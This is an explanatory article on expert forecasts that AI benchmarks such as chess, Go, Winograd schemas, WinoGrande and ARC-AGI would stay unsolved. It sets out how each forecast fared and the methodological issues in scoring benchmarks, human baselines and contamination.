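# Expert Predictions That AI Benchmarks Would Stay Unsolved, and What Happened

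## Benchmarks, and what counts as a prediction that one will last

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with each other and with people. The tasks might be school mathematics problems, questions about photographs, or faults to repair in real software. Before such collections existed, board games served a similar purpose, and for decades a match against a strong chess or Go player was the best-known public test of a machine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument. They are useful when an evaluator is short of time, expertise or money, but they cannot serve every aim of evaluation.

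Experts have often said that a particular benchmark would stay unsolved for years, or that no system could pass it without real understanding. Such a statement is a durability claim, meaning a prediction that a named benchmark will stay unsolved for a stated time or until AI reaches some stated ability. These claims are usually hard to check against later results, partly because "unsolved" can mean that no system has matched people, that no system has come near full marks, or only that the best systems still do badly.

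### What a score means

The simplest score is the share of tasks that a system gets right. It depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it can see, remember and use during a test. It also depends on luck. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points, so a two-point lead on such a test is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

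A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Studies define the threshold differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. It measures saturation with an index, exp(−R²), that runs from 0 to 1, where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The paper calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the comparison. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as having 100. If the best model on that test scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, R is about 0.6 and the index is about 0.70, which the paper classes as high. If the fifth-best model scores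 88% instead, the index drops to about 0.04.

Of the 60 language benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models bunched together at 30% would also produce a high value, though nobody would call that benchmark solved. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching below the ceiling "stagnation" and admit that it is hard to tell apart from bunching at the ceiling in practice. The true ceiling may also be below 100%. They cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. A prediction that such a benchmark will last can come true because of faulty checks.

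Human scores are no more reliable. A human baseline is the score that a defined group of people reached under stated conditions, but benchmark makers often leave out the group, the conditions or both. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one mentioned a time limit. The team then had 153 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks. People got 67% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat the people who saw the picture briefly, but only six beat those who had unlimited time.

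No benchmark maker would set a serious baseline by showing people an image for 80 milliseconds, so that gap overstates the problem with ordinary human baselines. But the answer format also mattered. Human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when people chose from the benchmarks' original options, of which there were up to five, than when they chose between two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, accordingly calls for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Without those details, "better than humans" is a poor test of whether a benchmark has lasted as predicted.

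Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. The usual defence is a private test set, which the makers keep unpublished so that developers cannot train on it. NIST (2026) launched a testbed on this principle in July. Developers volunteer their models, and the agency tests them on data that the developers cannot access, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains.

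A private test set makes a score easier to trust, but it may not make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, too few to be conclusive. Trust in the score is what matters for judging predictions, because when systems solve a public benchmark, anyone who predicted it would last can reply that the systems had seen the answers. That reply is much harder to make when the test set is private.

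### Four kinds of durability claim

Predictions with a date are easy to judge if people agree on the pass mark. For example, "No system will pass before 2030" is false if a system passes in 2029, and true if none has passed by the start of 2030.

A prediction with no end date, such as "this will hold for several years at least", is less precise. It is wrong if a system passes the benchmark after eight months and right if the first pass takes ten years. If the first pass comes after two to five years, the speaker and critics can disagree about whether that counts as "several", so it is more honest to record the interval and leave the verdict open.

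Some claims are conditional on a method, such as the claim that systems will not pass a benchmark "by statistics alone" or by searching through possible moves. A pass refutes such a claim only if the system passed by the method the claimant ruled out. Checking this requires examining how the system works, and the claimant must have said beforehand what counts as that method. If a system passes by combining the old method with something new, the claim is still literally true, but anyone who took it to mean that the benchmark would stay unsolved has been misled.

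Some claims are about what passing a benchmark would mean. "Whatever passes this test must understand" is a conditional claim with no date. It implies that the benchmark will last only when combined with the belief that machine understanding is a long way off. Only a system that passes without understanding would contradict the claim, so a perfect score alone does not. Showing that a system lacks understanding requires a test independent of the benchmark, and usually nobody has one, because the benchmark was supposed to be the test of understanding.

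When a machine gets a perfect score, one person can conclude that the machine understands, while another concludes that the test never measured understanding. The second person has given up the claim that the test measures understanding, but the score did not force them to. The score can, however, refute the forecast that often accompanies that claim, that no machine will achieve such a score for a long time.

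### Scoring a probability

Some forecasters give probabilities, which need a different kind of check, since a person who gave an event a 10% chance has not been proved wrong when it happens. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. The Brier score grades each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

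Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to some system passing a benchmark by December, and a system does pass. The score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If no system had passed, it would have been (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each, whatever the outcome.

A single score of 0.81 looks terrible, but it takes a batch of forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts of 10% and one of the events happens, the average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. If three of the ten happen, the average rises to 0.25, and the forecaster would have done as well by saying 50% every time. Most of the famous claims that a benchmark would last were made one at a time and without a number attached, so nobody can score them this way.

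### Chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided that the rules let it compete. Simon (1998), in *Re*, an email to a colleague who wanted the citation, wrote that the prediction was made at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America and published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk, which included three more ten-year forecasts: a computer would prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. The chess forecast is the opposite of a dated durability claim, because it gave a date by which computers would succeed. It failed, since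 the deadline passed in 1967 and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match until 1997.

Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He thought this reflected a basic circularity in judging a position. A program has to know which pieces are in danger, but danger depends on what defends a piece, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of those things can't be defined without already knowing which pieces are in danger. A program can use crude fixed definitions and play badly, or it can keep working through the circular definitions and never move. People avoid this problem, Dreyfus argued, because they tolerate ambiguity and make each notion only as precise as the move requires. He therefore put chess and Go in a class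 of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and held that significant progress on them would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

This claim is conditional on method, but it is sweeping because it rules out any digital computer. Dreyfus soon lost a chess game to a new program by Richard Greenblatt. Papert, who arranged the game, describes it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a hostile memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's own line about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

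Dreyfus had a point about that one sentence, since it is in the present tense. Papert's stronger objection was to the word "significant". If Greenblatt's program was not a significant development, then machines could apparently reach decent tournament play without crossing Dreyfus's boundary, and the optimists he had accused of near self-delusion were not asking for anything unreasonable. If it was significant, then Dreyfus had been wrong about chess, and his way of finding the boundary could not be trusted elsewhere. Dreyfus had given no criterion for significance, so readers could not tell which was the case. Papert also asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity might do better, a question that Dreyfus had ignored and that turned out to matter a great deal. Deep Blue was a digital computer that won mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and on any ordinary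 reading of "significant" it refuted the claim.

Other doubters' predictions held up. In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet £500 against two AI researchers, John McCarthy and Donald Michie, that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won that bet and a second one covering the next five years. He later predicted that 1997 would be the first year in which a program beat a reigning world champion. All this comes from Levy's own account in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, and people tend to retell their successful predictions more than their failed ones. Still, the 1968 bet is a model of a dated claim because it had a named player, a clear result, a deadline and money at stake.

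After Deep Blue, attention moved to Go, which has far too many possible lines of play for the same kind of search. In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told George Johnson of the New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." It took nineteen years. Hut had underestimated machines, the opposite of Simon and Newell's mistake. Taken literally, "may be" rules nothing out, but when Johnson went back to him in 2016, for an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut called the statement a prediction and said he had been "way off".

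People closer to the work did better, though not well. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired magazine in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap, but added that he did not like making predictions. The same estimate was still current on 27 January 2016, when *Game over?* (Le Roux, 2016) reported that a win at Go "was thought to be about a decade off" and that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had just beaten a professional champion five games to nil. Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, who had both written game-playing programs, knew of that result when they told Scientific American, weeks before AlphaGo's March match against the top player Lee Sedol, that they expected Lee to win. He lost four games to one, two years after Coulom's ten-year estimate.

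Johnson also made a claim about what a computer's win at Go would mean, which people can dispute even when they agree on the result. In 1997 he wrote that the defeat of a human Go champion would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". He took this back in 2016, after the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out to him that AlphaGo only recognised patterns on Go boards and could not carry its skill over even to a similar game with different rules. McCarthy had reacted similarly to Deep Blue. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for Science, he took the vast amount of computing the machine needed as a measure of how little researchers understood about the principles of intelligence. Google DeepMind (2026), looking back on the match in Seoul, instead emphasises a move in the second game that professional commentators first took for a mistake, and sees a creative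 spark in it.

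## Winograd schemas and common sense

Chess and Go programs could win without any information about the world beyond the board, but understanding an ordinary sentence seemed to require a lot of it. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on this difference. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the full version in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). One item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A program has to identify which object is too big, and the answer is obviously the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase.

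A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two and share an ambiguous pronoun, which refers to a different thing in each. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. In it, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. "They" are the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second.

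The word swap was meant to defeat simple tricks. A program that always picks the first noun, or follows any other rule that ignores the changed word, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program would score 50% on average.

A program could still use tricks that rely on the changed word itself, so Levesque and colleagues tried to choose sentences that ruled these out. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because a program could resolve "they" just by knowing that pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus "because it was going so fast", they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. They called a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large body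 of text would reliably solve it, and checked some doubtful cases by comparing the number of Google results.

### What the proposers claimed

The 2012 paper called the challenge "far beyond the current state of the art" but did not predict when it would be solved. Its forecasts were mostly about which methods would work. It said that access to a large corpus of English text "would likely not help much", as long as nobody had posted the answers online. In the councillors example, it called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" would let a program switch answers when one word replaced the other. The paper said the most likely route was to write common-sense knowledge in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it, as John McCarthy had proposed in 1959.

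They did not insist on that route. They wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it", and described the challenge as "agnostic about this matter". But in the same paper they wrote that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. The two passages are compatible only if a statistical system can learn world knowledge from text. They mention that someone might gather common-sense knowledge this way, but they give no way to tell whether a system has done so.

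The paper makes a stronger and a weaker claim about thinking. The stronger claim is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense". Defending it would have meant resolving a philosophical question that Alan Turing had avoided with his own test, so Levesque and colleagues settled for the weaker claim that anything that answers correctly is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. No score could refute the weaker claim, because working out what a pronoun refers to shows thinking in people, however a machine gets the same answer.

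Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, who were planning a competition, wrote in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that a system with the knowledge to answer the questions should support a wide range of common-sense reasoning, useful for planning, diagnosis and understanding stories. They added that the sooner a system won, the sooner everyone could use that reasoning.

### The people who expected it to fall

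Several colleagues told the proposers early on that passing the test would not show that a machine understood language. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reprints an email that Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, sent to Ernest Davis on 5 February 2011. Hofstadter expected "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding at all. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands, and that a prize would lead engineers to work on the narrow problem and ignore the larger one.

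Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could very likely solve the challenge. At a conference in 2012 Craig Boutilier pointed out that challenges often get solved eventually, and asked the proposers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Charles Ortiz, who later helped to organise the competition, was among those who suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would learn to game a narrow test without making real progress.

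Hofstadter's warning is recorded in a dated email, while the others come from the proposers' memories of talks and conversations. Nobody collected the opinions of colleagues who thought the test would hold, so these five warnings don't show what the field as a whole expected. Still, Hovy's prediction came true almost exactly. Vid Kocijan, the first author of the retrospective, was a graduate student when he built one of the systems that beat the challenge.

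### From chance to 90%

The organisers set the prize threshold at 90% or three points below the agreement among human annotators, whichever was higher. They also allowed for nobody entering. Six systems competed in 2016, on 60 related pronoun questions that did not come in pairs. The best system got 58%. Most of the others used explicit knowledge, but their makers had supplied only the facts needed for the published examples, and these systems did no better than chance on new questions. The organisers never ran the contest again.

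In later work on the explicit-knowledge route, the reasoning procedure itself worked fairly well, but nobody had a good way to automate supplying the background knowledge and translating the sentences into formal language. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a reasoning program by Arpit Sharma that solved 240 of 285 schema sentences when a person did both tasks, but only 120 when software did them.

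Language models took a different approach. A language model estimates how probable each word is in its context, and it learns to do this from large amounts of text, a stage that researchers call pretraining. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and compared the resulting probabilities. In the version that worked best, they scored only the words after the noun. For the trophy sentence, this means comparing

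P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the trophy")

with the same probability after "because the suitcase", and choosing the noun that gives the higher value. Ten models together scored 61.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and later papers credit the method with 63.7%.

Part of that came from flaws in the test. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences were not Google-proof. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which points to the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees. The group of language models scored 84% on those 37 sentences and 61% on the rest, so it did a little better than guessing even without the flawed sentences.

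The next step was fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on examples of one task. In May 2019 Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, started from BERT, a Google model that had learned by predicting hidden words. They hid the pronoun and trained BERT to fill the gap with the right noun, using about 1,300 easier sentences that students had written. For each sentence they minimised

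L = −log P(right) + α · max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β).

The first term falls as the right noun becomes more probable. The second adds a penalty unless the right noun scores higher than the wrong one by a margin β of 0.2. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 71.4%, and to 72.5% with additional training on 2.4 million sentences generated automatically from Wikipedia. Training on the Wikipedia sentences alone did not improve accuracy.

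The paired design helped the models. When the team halved the student-written set by keeping one sentence from each pair, the model scored 66.3%. With the same number of sentences in complete pairs, it scored 70.3%. Levesque and colleagues had introduced the word swap to block shortcuts, but it also helped the model learn efficiently which word mattered.

By November 2019 the score was 90.1%. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reached it in *WinoGrande* with RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT with more pretraining. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the student-written sentences gave 83.1%, about eleven points more than BERT had scored with similar data. Replacing those sentences with roughly 41,000 new ones from paid online workers added the last seven points. Better pretraining therefore contributed more to the gain than the larger collection of schemas did. According to the retrospective, OpenAI's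 GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 88.3% in 2020 with no fine-tuning on schemas.

Whether 90.1% counts as a pass depends on which human score it is compared with. An earlier study measured human accuracy at 92.1% on 143 of the sentences, while Sakaguchi and colleagues got 96.5% by taking the majority answer of three workers. If human accuracy is used in place of the annotator agreement in the prize rules, RoBERTa would have qualified under the first figure but not the second. RoBERTa was also tested on sentences that had been public for years, while the contest would have used unseen ones. Even so, the 2012 forecast was wrong, since the best score on the same 273 sentences had risen to 90.1% from the 52.8% that the best contest system scored three years earlier.

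### A failed forecast and a surviving doubt

The forecast about method was wrong. A large corpus of English text helped more than anything else, and explicit knowledge hardly helped at all. The 2012 sentence was about access to a corpus, and pretraining is a way of using one. The proposers may have had simple word counts in mind, which would explain the mistake, and the retrospective concedes that counting Google results was "much too simple a notion".

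The retrospective also considers whether passing the test shows common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the 2012 paper's three authors, wrote that Hofstadter, Boutilier, Hovy, Weld and Ortiz "all turned out to be correct". They said they themselves had assumed that machines would need common sense to resolve such pronouns because people use it to do so. They added that there was little evidence that language models could do common-sense reasoning consistently.

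This concession is generous but also convenient, because it lets the proposers accept that their forecast was wrong and still believe that machines lacked understanding. The 2020 review called being Google-proof the "least achievable constraint" and cited the success of statistical language models as the sign of this. Taken strictly, that argument can't be disproved, because if a statistical system's success shows that the sentences could be solved statistically, no statistical system could ever pass legitimately. The claim that these systems lack understanding therefore has to rest on evidence other than the score.

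Some of that evidence is good. The 37 flawed sentences can't account for much of a high score, since a system that got all of them right and guessed the others would average only 57%. Switching names provides stronger evidence. In 131 of the sentences, swapping the two names also swaps the correct answer. If Bob collapses and Carl comes to help, Bob is ill, but if the names are switched, Carl is ill. The fine-tuned BERT of May 2019 changed its answer correctly only 55% of the time. A rule-based system with an overall accuracy of 57% did so 90% of the time. So at that stage, the system with the higher overall accuracy was less consistent.

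Yanai Elazar and colleagues went further in 2021. They blamed lenient scoring, leftover cues in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in through training, and found that performance dropped significantly when they corrected for these. The retrospective relies heavily on this result, but notes that it concerned models fine-tuned on the task, not newer systems that had learned only from general text. The prediction in Hofstadter's email also fits models fine-tuned on pairs but not GPT-3. He expected clever tricks for one narrow problem, whereas the training that let GPT-3 resolve pronouns also let it do many unrelated things.

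### Making the sentences harder

WinoGrande tested whether the 90% score reflected common sense. Workers wrote its sentences under rules close to those for the original schemas, and Sakaguchi and colleagues then used a program to remove sentences with hidden patterns that gave away the answer. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random batch of 10,000 sentences. They discarded a sentence if at least three-quarters of the classifiers that had not trained on it answered correctly. They removed up to 500 sentences this way, then repeated the process on the rest. In one discarded pair, a monkey ignores some blocks and plays with some balls because he finds "them" exciting. A program could choose the balls by linking the positive word "exciting" to the object described positively, without understanding the sentence.

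On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94%. RoBERTa stayed at chance when trained on 9,248 filtered sentences, but reached about 75% when trained on 10,234 unfiltered ones. Most of what it could learn from was apparently in the sentences the filter had removed. That seems to count against the idea that it was learning to reason, although what it learned did carry over to filtered questions.

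Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the best models at the time would need over 118,000 training sentences to match people. Better models matched people before the training set grew that large. The retrospective lists a score of 91.3% in 2021, and HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a table of published results, lists a fine-tuned model at 96.1%, above the human score. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), a paper on translating the benchmark, describes it as less challenging for language models than anticipated.

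Kocijan and colleagues also criticized WinoGrande. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, and many were not Google-proof. One asks whether Justin, who has bipolar disorder, or Robert, who has anxiety, had "terrible nerves". These are real defects, but the researchers had already decided that a high score would not prove common sense.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's validation questions so that the gap came at the end of the sentence, and every model they tested did worse. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, dropped from 78% to 70%, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original Winograd sentences. The researchers concluded that WinoGrande scores overestimate models' reasoning.

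Memorisation seems a poor explanation for the WinoGrande results. Only 22 of the 1,267 validation questions appeared in the one contaminated training collection that the team could search, and the models did not do significantly better on those. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for results on the original Winograd sentences, since earlier work had found 58% of them in the same collection.

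Besides rewording the questions, Gevers and colleagues changed how they were scored. The usual method scores the words after the gap, which are the same for both candidates. With the gap at the end, no words follow it, so they scored the candidates themselves. This puts a long or rare noun at a disadvantage against a short or common one, whatever the sentence means. The team suggest that the new method measures understanding better, but they admit that the scoring change could explain the drop. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored only 66% on the original questions in their setup, compared with the 83.7% its developers report, so the setup may understate what models can do. None of the models in the comparison was among the most capable even in 2025.

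### Newer models and the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but only five of 53 models answered correctly and consistently in a follow-up test. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct answer is also weak evidence of common sense, since a model may answer "drive" because it has taken the car into account or because it always favours driving. The paper adapts Levesque's remedy, changing the question so that the right answer changes. If the purpose of the trip is to buy a gift card, a model that takes the car into account should switch to "walk", while one that always favours driving should still answer "drive".

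They built 100 such pairs, each differing by a small edit. In one, driving is the sensible choice for a couch, which is too heavy to carry, but not for a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the team kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. If a model takes the cautious option with probability p₁ when the hidden requirement applies and p₂ when it doesn't, its balanced accuracy is (p₁ + 1 − p₂) / 2, so a model that always says "drive" gets 50%.

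| | Cautious option when the requirement applies | Cautious option when it does not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human score, and the other nine models tested fell below it, some by only two or three points. The human score is inflated because it comes from the same ratings used to select pairs for the test. The nine models' most common mistake was being cautious when they didn't need to be. Claude Opus 4.6 never settled on the wrong answer when the requirement applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions. It ranked fourth under paired scoring, but would have ranked first if the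 test had included only questions where the requirement applied.

Li and colleagues also tested how distance affected seven open models' answers to the car wash question, varying it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference if a model recognises that the car must be there. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. One model always answered "drive", but only because its preference for walking was low to begin with. The Winograd debate lacked this kind of independent check. The result supports Hofstadter, because it shows that a model can be right for a reason that has little to do with the point of the question. But the method measures an immediate choice between two words, so it shows little about models that write out their reasoning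 first.

Some of the remaining failures are basic. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose the option that brought it there in only 47% of samples. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. These results are evidence against the organisers' hope that systems able to resolve pronouns would also be capable of a wide range of common-sense reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that language models can't acquire such reasoning from text, because two of the ten models made almost no errors of this kind, and the tests used model versions from July 2026.

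## The ARC puzzles

Winograd schemas seemed hard for machines because they required so much knowledge of the world. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test made up of puzzles that require almost no knowledge but are different every time. He named it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and people now call it ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet and his colleagues define as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. They released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025 and a set of small games, ARC-AGI-3, in 2026.

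### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. Suppose the first grid always contains closed green outlines on a black background, and the second contains the same outlines filled with yellow. The test-taker has to work out that the rule is to fill closed shapes. The test-taker then sees a new grid, with outlines of other sizes in other places, and has to produce the whole output grid. An outline with a gap should stay empty. The test-taker gets two attempts.

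The rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes counting, symmetry, simple geometry and the idea of an object. Chollet wanted every puzzle to have its own rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, gives two reasons. A system can't memorise the answer to a puzzle unlike any other, and a handful of examples is too few for statistical learning that needs masses of data.

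Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a high score on a familiar task is evidence of skill but not necessarily of intelligence, because someone may have stored enough solutions in the system. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why this matters in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, on 11 June 2024. He explained that many insects get by on behaviour that evolution has fixed in their nervous systems, but people can't, because the world keeps changing and no amount of preparation covers what comes next. Similarly, a system trained on millions of tasks has still seen practically none of the possible ones.

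He applied this to large language models (LLMs), which he described as a big "interpolative memory" full of small programs. In his account, a model given a school mathematics problem finds a template that fits and fills in the new numbers. ARC was supposed to test what happens when no template fits and the system has to build a new program from pieces of old ones. Patel objected that children also need years of drill before they can do algebra, and that models seem to pick up more general ways of reasoning as they grow. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs stored knowledge to work with, but he argued that "generality is not specificity scaled up" and that adding more knowledge would never produce general intelligence.

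An observer cannot tell just from a model's answer whether it retrieved a program from memory or built a new one. The test can distinguish the two only if its puzzles are new to the model, and much of the later argument about ARC was about whether they were.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the language models

The early results supported Chollet. In 2020 he ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and 913 teams entered. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI released at about the same time, scored zero. Four years later GPT-4o scored 5%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, a page introducing the next version of the puzzles, reports that language models grew 50,000-fold in scale over the life of the first version.

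People found the puzzles much easier, though how much easier depended on who took them. Chollet told Patel that average people had scored about 85%, that any smart person should get 90–95%, and that a five-year-old could get over half. Patel replied that the 85% came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who may not be typical. ARC Prize (2025) later reported a lower average of 64.2%. A human panel scored 98%, but it got credit for any puzzle that at least two people had solved.

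Patel asked Chollet what it would mean if the biggest model scored 80% in a year's time. Chollet replied with his best-known forecast, saying he was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%" by then. He immediately added that it might happen, but that he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory.

On the same day, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced a contest with a prize pool of over $1 million. Half a million dollars was for the first team to reach 85%, and Knoop did not expect anyone to win it that year. "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve," he told Patel. His forecast was about the contest, where programs had to run offline on one ageing graphics chip within 12 hours. Those limits made the puzzles harder to solve, so his forecast was more likely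 to come true than Chollet's.

One result already suggested that progress could be faster. A contestant named Jack Cole had reached 35% with a language model about a thousandth the size of the leading ones. He had trained it on millions of generated puzzles and then, for each test puzzle, trained it a little more on that puzzle's examples before it answered. Without this step, Chollet said, such a model got 1% or 2%. Patel reported that people who believed in scaling also thought models needed some way to adapt during a test, but expected it to be a relatively simple addition. Chollet disagreed: "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything."

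### o3

OpenAI had a system that could do it six months later. On 20 December 2024 Chollet published test results for a preview of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores on 100 semi-private puzzles, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to show to the companies whose models it tests. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing.

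The second run used 5.7 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or 57 million per puzzle. At the prices ARC Prize later used, the first run cost about $26 a puzzle and the second about $4,560. Chollet had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. He still thought the result was a breakthrough and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

Whether this refuted his forecast depends partly on cost. The cheaper run fell short of 80%, but the expensive one passed it with almost half of the year left. Patel didn't mention cost in his question, so on a plain reading Chollet's doubt was misplaced. The released version of o3 was a different model. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an ARC Prize score of 53% for it on the first test at its medium setting. So for some time after December,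 the public couldn't use anything that did as well as the preview.

It also depends on whether o3 counts as an LLM in Chollet's sense. He thought that, unlike older LLMs, o3 builds a new program for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model to judge them. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. Good evidence supports the narrower point about scale. GPT-4.5, a very large model without this kind of reasoning, scored 10.3% in March 2025, and a year later the foundation wrote that such models still did poorly.

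But Chollet admitted that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked, so his description of the search was a guess. Even if he guessed right, he had overestimated how hard it would be to add adaptation to language models when he spoke to Patel. OpenAI managed it within months, in a system that was still a language model writing text. Anyone who took "LLMs can't do this" to mean that OpenAI's next few products couldn't do it would have been badly wrong.

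He deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind. In June he told Patel that he needed to see models adapt to tasks that were truly new to them. In December he said that o3 did this and that no GPT model had done it before.

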